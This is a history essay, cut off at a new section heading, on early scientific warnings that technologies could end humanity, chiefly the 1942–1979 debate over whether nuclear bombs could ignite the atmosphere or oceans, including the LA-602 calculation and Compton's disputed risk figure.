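# Early scientific warnings that particular technologies could end humanity, 1942 to the 1980s

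## The idea of human extinction before the atomic bomb

Between 1942 and the 1980s, scientists in several fields asked whether a particular technology could kill every human being. Physicists designing the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might ignite the air. Over the next four decades, others asked much the same about hydrogen bombs, thinking machines, pesticides, an odd form of water, genetically altered bacteria, supersonic aircraft and the smoke from burning cities. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the research field that now studies such dangers together, Beard and Torres (2024) call these people "concerned scientists", meaning researchers who saw something in their own field that could do humanity great harm and tried to alert politicians and the public. These scientists did not have that research field's term, existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom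 coined in 2002 and which covers permanent ruin as well as extinction.

An extinction mechanism is a physical, biological or social chain of causes by which everyone could die. The idea that one might exist is fairly recent. Stories about the end of the world are very old, but the Mesopotamian flood myth, which may be the first story anyone wrote down, leaves two people alive. Beard and Torres point out that in religious accounts someone always remains, whether as survivors on Earth, as souls in an afterlife or through a new cycle of rebirth. Naturalistic extinction leaves no one, and it results from the ordinary laws of nature rather than a god's decision.

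### Why the idea came late

Beard and Torres give four reasons why scientists took so long to consider human extinction. One is that they doubted any species could die out. According to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's summary of that historian's work, fossil hunters kept finding remains that matched no living animal, and the naturalist John Ray insisted that the creatures must still be alive in some unexplored region. This became harder to believe after the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, because such large animals would be harder to overlook than shellfish.

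The extinction of the mammoth still gave people little reason to think humans could go extinct, as long as they believed humans were separate from nature. Beard and Torres think this belief stayed prominent at least until Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). If humans descend from other animals, there is no obvious reason they can't go extinct as other animals have.

Beard and Torres think that almost all ideas about the end of the world were religious until the nineteenth century. Moynihan argues that an apocalypse, a word that means "unveiling", is close to the opposite of an extinction. God brings about an apocalypse for a reason, and conscious life usually continues in some better place. An extinction would serve no purpose, and the rest of the universe would go on as before.

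The remaining obstacle was that scientists did not agree on any way humanity could be wiped out. The one exception, from the 1850s on, was the second law of thermodynamics, by which usable energy runs down over time. It implied that the Sun must eventually go cold, and in 1870 the American geologist Alexander Winchell described the last man looking out over a frozen Earth. But that end was immensely far off, and nothing humans did could affect it. Beard and Torres date agreement on any other way of annihilating humanity to the second half of the twentieth century. This obstacle matters most to the history of technological warnings because it is the only one of the four that laboratory work could remove.

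Beard and Torres's late dates fit what scientists as a body accepted better than what individuals were prepared to think, though. Moynihan, in an article for The Conversation, collects many earlier remarks. David Hume wrote in 1754 that "man, equally with every animal and vegetable, will partake" in extinction. In 1802 the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers suggested that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the ruins of a shattered planet, and calculated how soon something similar might happen to the Earth. When a fellow dinner guest asked Denis Diderot in the 1760s whether humans would die out, he said yes, but that they would evolve again after some millions of years. Moynihan thinks the assumption that humans would evolve again did more than anything else to keep people calm, because losing one planet's worth of people hardly mattered in a universe full of human-like beings.

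Novelists also imagined human extinction early. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a worldwide plague leaves a single survivor. Moynihan credits the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevskii with first proposing, in the 1830s and 1840s, that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology, some years before Samuel Butler wrote about machines. None of these writers could identify a specific machine or substance that would cause extinction.

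### A candidate from physics

Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working at McGill University in Montreal, worked out that radioactivity is the breakdown of atoms of one element into atoms of another. They set out this explanation in *Radioactive Change* (Rutherford and Soddy, 1903) and a handful of companion papers. In a book for general readers, Soddy (1920) described radium as an element "undergoing spontaneous disintegration". The process gives off far more energy per atom than any chemical reaction.

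Torres (2023), in a history of the idea of extinction, describes the worry that followed. If one atom can break down, its breakdown might spread to neighbouring atoms, and a "planetary chain reaction" would turn the Earth's elements into helium. Soddy himself described a different version to the Corps of Royal Engineers in 1904. He thought that all heavy matter probably holds as much energy as radium, and that whoever found the lever to release it would have "a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose" (quoted in Today in Science History, an online collection of quotations). Soddy's weapon would have to be used deliberately, whereas the chain reaction could start by accident.

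There was little evidence for either version. Soddy was generalising from radium to all heavy matter, and he had no idea what the lever might be. The infection version conflicted with the fact that radioactive atoms decay at a rate unaffected by neighbouring atoms. Three decades later Irène Joliot-Curie (1935), in *Conférence Nobel (1935)*, the lecture she shared with her husband Frédéric, could still say that decay follows fixed rules which nobody had managed to influence.

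The nucleus is the tiny core that holds nearly all of an atom's mass. In *fission*, a heavy nucleus such as uranium's splits into lighter ones. In *fusion*, light nuclei such as hydrogen's join to make a heavier one. When either reaction releases energy, the products weigh slightly less than the starting particles, and the missing mass *m* is released as energy *E* according to Einstein's formula E = mc², where *c* is the speed of light. A *chain reaction* is any process in which each event sets off more events of the same kind.

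Whether a chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new events that each event causes. One starting event leads to kⁿ events in the *n*th round. With k = 2, the eightieth round alone has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ events, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. With k = 0.9, the chain dies out after ten events in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). A reaction can therefore release an enormous amount of energy per atom and still die out. The fears of the 1920s and 1930s all depended on *k* being greater than one, but nobody who voiced them had a value for it.

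The British chemist Francis Aston came closest to having numbers. He weighed atoms with an instrument called the mass spectrograph, work that won him the 1922 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and showed that a helium atom weighs slightly less than four hydrogen atoms. In *Isotopes* (1922), he calculated that about one gram of hydrogen, the quantity in 9 cubic centimetres of water, would lose 0.0077 grams on turning into helium. Multiplying that loss by the square of the speed of light gave an energy of 6.93 × 10¹⁸ ergs, or about 200,000 kilowatt hours. He wrote that this was at last a source of energy large enough to explain the heat of the Sun.

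He then warned that the energy, once released, might prove uncontrollable and "by its intense violence detonate all neighbouring substances". All the hydrogen on Earth might then transform at once, and the success of the experiment would be "published at large to the universe as a new star". The "new star" refers to novae, faint stars that suddenly flare up. Astronomers of the time could not explain them.

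Aston used the passage more than once, with slightly different wording. In the book the disaster is a "remote possibility". In his Nobel lecture on 12 December 1922, *Mass Spectra and Isotopes*, it is the "remotest possibility", according to the text in Today in Science History's *Francis William Aston Quotes*. He was more reassuring still at a British Association meeting in Hull that year. According to *Miracles of the Mighty Atom* (1922), a New Zealand newspaper's report of the talk, he described the Earth's hydrogen and all its inhabitants scattered into space, and then called the probability of this "practically negligible". It is hard to know what he based any of these phrases on. Aston had calculated how much energy hydrogen contains, but not whether one fusing group of atoms would make the next group fuse, which the disaster would require.

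*Gambling with the Atom* (1922), published in the same newspaper a few months earlier, stated the problem better. It told readers that physicists were trying to explode an atom of hydrogen, and that this might set off every other atom in the world as one grain of gunpowder sets off a magazine. Much of its science is wrong (it claims that knocking electrons off a heavier atom turns it into helium), but it makes a useful comparison. A match held to dry paper burns all of it, while a match held to a lump of coal burns only a speck before the fire goes out. Nitrogen in the air behaves like the coal, since lightning has always burned a little of it and the rest has never caught. The article said that scientists did not know whether hydrogen would behave like the paper or the coal. It also quoted an unnamed Oxford physicist's theory that a nova occurs when "some fool on each star" has just found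 out how to ignite hydrogen.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie raised the subject again in Stockholm thirteen years to the day after Aston's lecture. He and Irène had won the chemistry prize for making new radioactive elements, and his half of the lecture, *Chemical Evidence of the Transmutation of Elements*, was mostly about how to identify amounts too small to weigh. The strongest sources then available produced less than 10⁻¹⁵ grams, a few million atoms at most. At the end, he said he expected that researchers who could build and break elements at will would learn to produce explosive chains of transmutations ("à caractère explosif"). If these spread through matter, they would release a vast amount of usable energy. If the "contagion" reached all the elements of the planet, one could only anticipate the consequences with apprehension. He too mentioned novae, as perhaps the same process occurring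 in a star. He assumed that researchers would try to bring the process about, and hoped they would take the necessary precautions, which he did not specify.

By then the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had a more definite idea. Torres recounts that in 1933 Szilard read in *The Times* that Rutherford had dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", which irritated him. Rutherford had a decent argument. Physicists were bombarding nuclei with charged particles, which the nuclei repelled, so only about one in ten million hit. Szilard saw that neutrons, which carry no charge, would get through. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction would keep itself going and multiply. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which "atomic bombs" destroy whole cities, and he quickly understood that his chain reaction might make such bombs possible.

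Szilard lacked an element that behaved this way. In 1938 a team in Berlin discovered that uranium splits when neutrons strike it, and in March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn set up a screen that would flash if the splitting uranium gave off neutrons. At first they saw nothing, to their relief, but then they noticed that they had not plugged the screen in. Once they did, it flashed. Szilard later recalled going home that night with very little doubt that "the world was headed for grief".

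*Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery, concludes that the possibility of a hugely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939, and that few people thought hard about what it would mean.

The discovery of fission made a bomb likely, but it also made it seem less likely that a nuclear reaction would spread through ordinary matter, as some had feared. A fission chain reaction runs on neutrons and needs uranium or something very like it. It stops at the edge of the metal because the surrounding air and rock do not split and release more neutrons. Aston's own worries had already shifted to how people would use atomic energy. In 1936 he told an audience that man would certainly release it one day, and that one could only hope he would not use it exclusively for "blowing up his next door neighbour". Fusion, however, can spread by heat, and its possible fuels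 include light elements that are plentiful in air and water, so the bomb's designers had to reconsider the danger of a spreading reaction in 1942.

### Extinction, collapse and mass death

Soddy talked of destroying the Earth, Aston of destroying all its inhabitants, and Szilard of grief. These are very different degrees of harm. In *mass death*, a great many people die, but societies may carry on. In a *collapse of civilisation*, governments, trade, industry and food supply stop working across most of the world, whatever the death toll. *Extinction* means nobody is left.

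In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster that killed one person in ten would kill 800 million, around ten times the toll of the Second World War, and leave 7.2 billion alive. A disaster that killed 99 in every hundred would leave 80 million, about the population of Germany. Civilisation would almost certainly collapse, but far more people would be alive than at any time before farming. Even if 9,999 in every 10,000 died, 800,000 would remain.

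Those last survivors would also be the people hardest for the disaster to reach, rather than a random sample. They would include islanders, submarine crews, the staff of polar stations, and people with deep shelters and plenty of stored food. So a good argument that something would kill 99 per cent of humanity may give little reason to think it would kill the rest. Someone who claims it would cause extinction must also argue that it would reach everywhere or that the survivors would later die out.

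The spreading atomic reaction that Aston and Joliot-Curie imagined would either die out near the apparatus or consume the planet, so no further argument is needed to show that it would kill everyone if it spread. Most later warnings concern harms that come in degrees, which makes it harder to distinguish very many deaths from extinction.

### What to ask of each case

Five questions apply to every warning. What steps would lead from the trigger to human extinction? Who raised the warning, and did they do so at the time or only recall it later? How did anyone test it? Who decided whether the work should go ahead? What is the status of the warning now?

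Aston in 1922 and Joliot-Curie in 1935 spoke publicly about the possibility that a nuclear reaction could turn the Earth into a new star. Neither tested the idea, and there was nothing yet to decide, since no laboratory could start the reaction. Aston was right that hydrogen fusion powers the Sun, and the *Speed read* on stellar reactors at NobelPrize.org credits Hans Bethe with the theory of how it can keep the Sun shining for billions of years. The Sun lasts that long partly because ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly. Even at the Sun's centre, a hydrogen nucleus takes billions of years on average to fuse with another, so the hydrogen in the sea is in no danger of exploding all at once. Aston and Joliot-Curie were also partly right about novae, which astronomers now attribute to runaway fusion in hydrogen that a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, has pulled from a companion star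 and compressed with its gravity.

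## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air or the sea

### Teller's question at Berkeley

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory the next year, met a small group of physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight who came, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already more interested in a bigger weapon. In 1941 Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton.

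During these discussions Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan printed as a transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can rearrange into carbon and oxygen, releasing energy. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen hot enough to react too, the reaction could spread around the world. This is called atmospheric ignition, although the air would undergo nuclear fusion rather than burn.

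Bethe checked whether nitrogen nuclei would react with each other. A nitrogen nucleus carries seven positive charges, so two of them repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. They react only if they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion, or occasionally by *tunnelling*, a quantum effect that lets a particle pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over. Bethe found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and he remembered Teller accepting this very quickly.

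Oppenheimer had meanwhile gone by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Compton drove him from the station to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Compton was also the leading expert on how X-rays scatter off electrons, which mattered because the answer depended on how fast very hot air loses energy as X-rays. The trip took place in the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos opened, though some accounts put it in 1943. The 2023 film *Oppenheimer* has him consult Albert Einstein instead, which Wiescher and Langanke think unlikely because Einstein knew little about nuclear reactions.

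Compton later wrote that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind (quoted in Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in his memoir *Atomic Quest* that he and Oppenheimer agreed they needed further experiments to rule out the danger. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that Compton treated the question as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

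Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a German bomb could have set off the same disaster, so stopping the American project would not have removed the danger. A similar question apparently came up in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction would stay under control or might continue through the Earth, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer remembered that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Speer's question reflected the older worry that fission could spread through ordinary matter. Teller's worry was harder to dismiss because nitrogen would release energy if it fused.

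### Trinity

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, whom Bethe called "a very good calculator". References survive to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, LA-001, but it remains unpublished. The physicists therefore seem to have had a written answer two years before they tested a bomb, though it's uncertain how closely its reasoning matched that of their postwar report.

The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Carr (2021) recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that in the last hours before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether a successful explosion would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, was annoyed at first but later decided that Fermi's talk had calmed people down. Bethe also remembered the bet as a joke to relieve the tension. He said his own worry that morning was that the bomb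 wouldn't go off, because he had helped design the device that started its chain reaction.

James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, was watching from the base camp and briefly thought that Teller's disaster had happened. He had expected a quick flash, but the light seemed to last for seconds. He wrote that his "instantaneous reaction" was that something had gone wrong and the atmosphere had caught fire, which people near him had joked about a few minutes earlier. A physicist's assurance that this couldn't happen had not entirely calmed him.

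Teller wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945 that careful calculations showed "not the remotest possibility" of the Super, the planned hydrogen bomb, igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the Super at the time, and it suited him to make the earlier calculation look less certain than the new one. He can hardly have thought Trinity very dangerous, since he went to watch it, and Carr describes him putting on suntan lotion.

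### The underwater test

After the war, the US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs among empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a series of tests called Operation Crossroads. At least one bomb would explode underwater, which made people worry that it could ignite the sea.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under high pressure, wrote to Bethe. On 13 March 1946 Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves. Bridgman, who would win the Nobel Prize later that year, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory", and he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He doesn't seem to have expected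 the sea to explode. He was more afraid that the public would learn that scientists had taken such a gamble on flimsy evidence, and would turn against science altogether.

Bethe (1946) answered such letters in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, two days after Bradbury forwarded Bridgman's. He first explained that the surrounding air or water reaches only about 1 million degrees, because the bomb's uranium or plutonium also has to heat a much greater weight of casing and machinery. The centre of an ordinary star was then estimated to be about 20 million degrees, and fusion slows enormously as the temperature falls. Even in the Sun, protons would need several million years to use up the carbon they react with, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. The fusion of two protons is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁷.

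Several scientists had asked Bethe why stars can keep a reaction going if water can't. He answered that heat escapes slowly from the Sun's centre because the surrounding gas is nearly as hot and radiation leaks through it very slowly. A bomb heats a small region surrounded by cold water, and radiation carries the energy away almost at once. Even if the water reached 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce at least 10²⁶ times too little energy to replace what was lost.

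Bethe also considered whether the theory might be wrong. He thought it was unusually reliable here, because the nuclei in heated air or water move more slowly than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, and physicists knew how to extrapolate to lower energies. The main danger was a *resonance*, an energy at which two nuclei react much more readily than usual. He allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found that the reaction would fall short of ignition by many powers of ten. He also wrote that nobody should test an improved bomb without a fresh and detailed check, and that the danger of nuclear war was immeasurably greater than the danger of the physics being wrong.

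This was a good reply to the question of whether the sea would explode, but only a partial reply to Bridgman, who wanted to know what entitled a few physicists to rely on such arguments on everyone else's behalf. There is no sign that his letter changed the Navy's plans. In a speech quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, the commander of the tests, Admiral William Blandy, assured the public that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas, "letting all the ships on all the oceans drop down to the bottom". He also promised that it would not destroy gravity. The sea did not ignite when the Navy exploded a bomb underwater in Bikini's lagoon on 25 July 1946.

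### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument about the air in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity and three weeks after the underwater test. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) dates it six months before Trinity, a common mistake that makes the report look like the basis for approving the test. Bridgman's letter may have prompted the three men to write up the argument, but the only evidence is the timing.

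Bethe had started from the temperature a bomb can produce. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first ignored that limit and supposed that a patch of air had already reached a given temperature, however high. They asked whether fusion would then release energy faster than the air lost it. If it did, the patch would heat its surroundings and the reaction would spread. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made ignition seem more likely.

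They first looked for the most dangerous reaction. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and yield comparatively little energy, so the worst case is a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei. Of the outcomes that could help sustain a chain reaction, the one that releases the most energy produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They put the energy released at 17.7 MeV. (One MeV, or million electronvolts, is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through a million volts.) They assumed every reaction released this much, although real ones would often release less. They also considered hydrogen, because an explosion over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam, and concluded that protons (hydrogen nuclei) hitting nitrogen would not add much.

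They then needed to know how often the nuclei would react. This depends on the *cross section*, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Its unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, about the area of a uranium nucleus seen face on. Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller took it to be the full geometrical area of the colliding nuclei, about 2 barns, as if every pair that touched would fuse. They ran the calculation both with a cross section of 2 barns at all speeds and with one that dropped sharply for slow collisions, where the nuclei would have to tunnel through their mutual repulsion.

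Each reaction uses up two nuclei, so the energy gained per nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. With σ fixed at 2 barns, this comes to 0.42 √T MeV per microsecond. T is the temperature, which physicists in this field also express in MeV: a temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. At 10 MeV the gain is therefore about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus.

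The air loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures its atoms have separated into bare nuclei and free electrons, and the nuclei pass energy to the electrons by colliding with them. When an electron is deflected by a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray, a process called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape with their energy. The electrons end up cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

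Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the loss by the gain to get what they called the *safety factor*. A value above 1 means the patch cools down. At lower temperatures the factor is in the thousands, because few nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. It falls as the temperature rises, which they described as the one disquieting feature of their results. The lowest value is "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature", where the patch still loses roughly 2 MeV per microsecond through radiation and gains 1.3 from fusion. Many scans of the report are too blurred to read at this point, but Wiescher quotes the sentence in full.

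A factor of 1.6 is a small margin for a risk to the whole atmosphere. If the true cross section had been twice the assumed value of 2 barns, air at 10 MeV would have gained more energy than it lost. But 2 barns was already about as large as the cross section could plausibly be, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, more than 100,000 times the temperature Bethe gave for air next to a bomb.

The hot region would also have to be large. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so they would carry their energy out of a much smaller region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated the energy needed to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV. The sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, each with an average energy of 15 MeV at that temperature, so the nuclei need 6 × 10³² MeV in total, and the electrons need some more. A kilogram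 of uranium or plutonium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom in it splits, so heating the sphere would take about 1.5 million kilograms.

According to Carr, Trinity's core held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The official yield of 21 kilotons means that only a little over 1 kilogram split. A bomb able to heat the sphere would need 250,000 times as much plutonium as Trinity contained, and all of it would have to split. Its yield would be about 29,000 megatons, nearly 600 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. This assumes that all the bomb's energy heats the air, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could do so in this way, so Trinity fell short by a factor of more than 100 million. They thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous for its size, since less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb, but one large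 enough would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

They also examined a variant in which the nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen, the reaction Bethe remembered Teller proposing. Those heavier nuclei stop much sooner in air, so a sphere of about 7 metres would be enough, less than a five-hundredth of the volume needed for the other reaction. This makes the reaction much easier to start, but it releases less energy, so the energy lost to radiation exceeds the energy released by a wider margin.

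Another obstacle gets worse as the hot region grows. In a large enough volume, X-rays on their way out collide with fast electrons and take energy from them, so the air loses energy even faster. This is the reverse of the effect Compton had discovered, in which X-rays lose energy to electrons. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expected this loss to stop any reaction within a few hundred metres, even if one had somehow started.

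"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends less confidently than it begins. The abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last page says only that it is unreasonable to expect one, and admits a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going. It adds that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactivity. Because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, the paper calls "further work on the subject highly desirable".

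Wiescher thinks that secret wartime work at the University of Notre Dame's accelerator gave the physicists a basis for their figures on how fast electrons and X-rays carry energy away. They had no comparable experiments on how fast nitrogen fuses. The project's official history, also secret, nevertheless declared that the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere was "assured by science and common sense". It left open a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth by some unknown process, and expressed hope that a better understanding of exploding stars, which Aston and Joliot-Curie had pointed to before the war, would help to settle the matter.

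### Compton's three in a million

The public heard little of this until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a newspaper magazine. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the main passages. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above "approximately three in one million". According to her, the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work went on. Horgan misreports this as one in three million, which is one-ninth the chance.

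Bethe rejected Buck's story, writing in 1976 that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying about the question because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's much better ones. Bethe's memory of these events wasn't perfect (he misdated Compton's interview to 1947 or 1948), but he had done the first calculation himself, while Buck was reporting a conversation about physics she had no training in. Compton's own account, as Ord quotes it, contains almost the same outburst about slavery and the final curtain but doesn't give a figure for the risk.

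It is very doubtful that anyone computed a probability. LA-602 compares two rates to determine whether the air would cool. A probability could only describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, such as overlooking a reaction, and neither LA-602 nor Bethe's article gives such an estimate. A remark by Teller is slight evidence that a number of this kind was circulating, though. In the Web of Stories interview, he says that later work improved "our assurance of one in a million" to one in many trillions. He was plainly describing how sure he felt. Compton may have been doing the same when he talked to Buck, who then took the figure for a calculated result.

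More recent attempts to estimate the probability are no better. *P4 2 Atmospheric Ignition*, a short student paper by Fotedar, Owusu Boamah and McCrea from the University of Leicester, puts the probability of Trinity starting a chain reaction at about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Another version of the same abstract gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is more than 10³⁰ times larger. Both numbers depend on the physics being right, so neither includes the chance that it was wrong.

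Ord thinks the chance of an error in the calculations deserved more attention. Nobody outside the project reviewed them because of wartime secrecy, and the people who did them were eager for the bomb to work. He suggests that the project could have set up a second team to study the question independently, or a "red team" to argue as strongly as possible against going ahead. He also points to the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, which released three times the predicted energy because Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord argues that if the same laboratory could make that error after years of work, it is hard to be sure that the chance of a major error in 1942 was below 1 per cent.

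He is right that the checking was poor for a question like this. Castle Bravo is weaker evidence about the answer itself. A threefold error would have mattered at the temperature where the safety factor was lowest, at 1.6, but no bomb could heat the air anywhere near that temperature. At the temperatures bombs do produce, the safety factor was many powers of ten, and only a far stranger mistake than the one about lithium could have overcome it. Bethe's confidence was almost certainly justified. But people who hadn't seen the calculations, including Compton, had no way of knowing that, and nobody consulted the rest of the world about the risk.

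A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 is equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, a small number compared with the war's toll. Bridgman would not have accepted this threshold, since he objected to even the slightest risk of this kind. It also doesn't fit well with Compton's own remark about preferring Nazi rule to the end of mankind.

### Measurements and later calculations

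The further work that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked for began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for a new cyclotron there, a machine that accelerates nuclei to high speeds, and it started running in 1952. Alexander Zucker and his colleagues used it to fire nitrogen at nitrogen and measure how often the nuclei fused. Zucker later said that, for security reasons, nobody had told him directly why anyone wanted the data. The first full-scale test of a hydrogen device also took place in 1952, so the results can't have done much to inform the decision to hold it.

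In 1946, LA-602 used a deliberately pessimistic guess of 2 barns for the fusion cross section. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was smaller, and later measurements suggest that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn. Halving the assumed value halves the energy gained, which would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 3.

Wiescher and Langanke also write that the growing power of bombs reduced the estimated safety margin. This is misleading, because the safety factor depends on how hot the air gets, and a bigger bomb mostly heats more air rather than making it hotter. Teller made much the same point in his 1945 letter to Fermi, where he wrote that energy would be no more concentrated in the Super than in an atomic bomb. The air did not ignite in 1961 when the Soviet Union exploded the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever tested,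 over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the fear in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin*. Dudley cited Buck's three in a million as an established result and warned that a nuclear explosion might still set off the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. He wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied that there were plenty of good reasons to oppose nuclear war and no need to add one "which simply is not true". Dudley conceded some points and proposed new ways the oceans might explode. The *Bulletin*'s editor then closed the correspondence, explaining that ordinary hydrogen needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to fuse, and that another reply from Bethe might prompt still more letters.

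Dudley's article also reached the government. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, was asked for an assessment and replied in a classified letter that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain such a reaction, even from bombs with unrealistically high yields. He was rude about Dudley's physics, which included a belief in "aether energy". But Dudley's request for a new calculation was reasonable, and it seems to have led to one.

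In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published an analysis in *Physical Review A* of the conditions a nuclear detonation would need to travel indefinitely through an atmosphere or an ocean. Nitrogen could not meet them. The best candidate was the deuterium in seawater, which fuses far more easily than ordinary hydrogen but makes up only about one in every 6,000 hydrogen atoms. Weaver and Wood found that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, one atom in 300, could sustain a detonation if something released 20 million megatons to start it, 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could detonate under any circumstances.

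Weaver and Wood's result made the answer much easier to trust than it had been in 1946. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had shown that one reaction would fail under assumptions they believed to be pessimistic, but had worried about kinds of burning they hadn't thought of. Weaver and Wood worked out how different the Earth would have to be for the air or sea to burn, and published their work in an open journal where anyone could check it. Teller later credited the Oak Ridge measurements and Wood's calculations with raising his own confidence. He also said that the ocean had never been the real worry, because its few deuterium nuclei are too far apart. Yet the ocean had alarmed Bridgman, and Compton had described that danger to Buck.

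In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful system. They named it after a calculation that Compton probably never had. In a 2026 comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about slowing AI development, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with a test anyway. Teller's concern was the nitrogen, and three years before the test Bethe had given him a reason to drop it.

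## How many bombs it would take to poison the whole Earth

A bomb can harm people on the other side of the world without igniting the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had noted in LA-602 that radioactive contamination from a big enough explosion might be catastrophic worldwide. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves unstable fragments called *fission products*, which give off radiation for seconds to decades and can travel far on the wind. Each bomb adds to the total, so physicists could estimate how many bombs it would take to kill everyone. Their estimates between 1945 and 1950 ranged from ten to ten billion.

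### Ten to a hundred Supers

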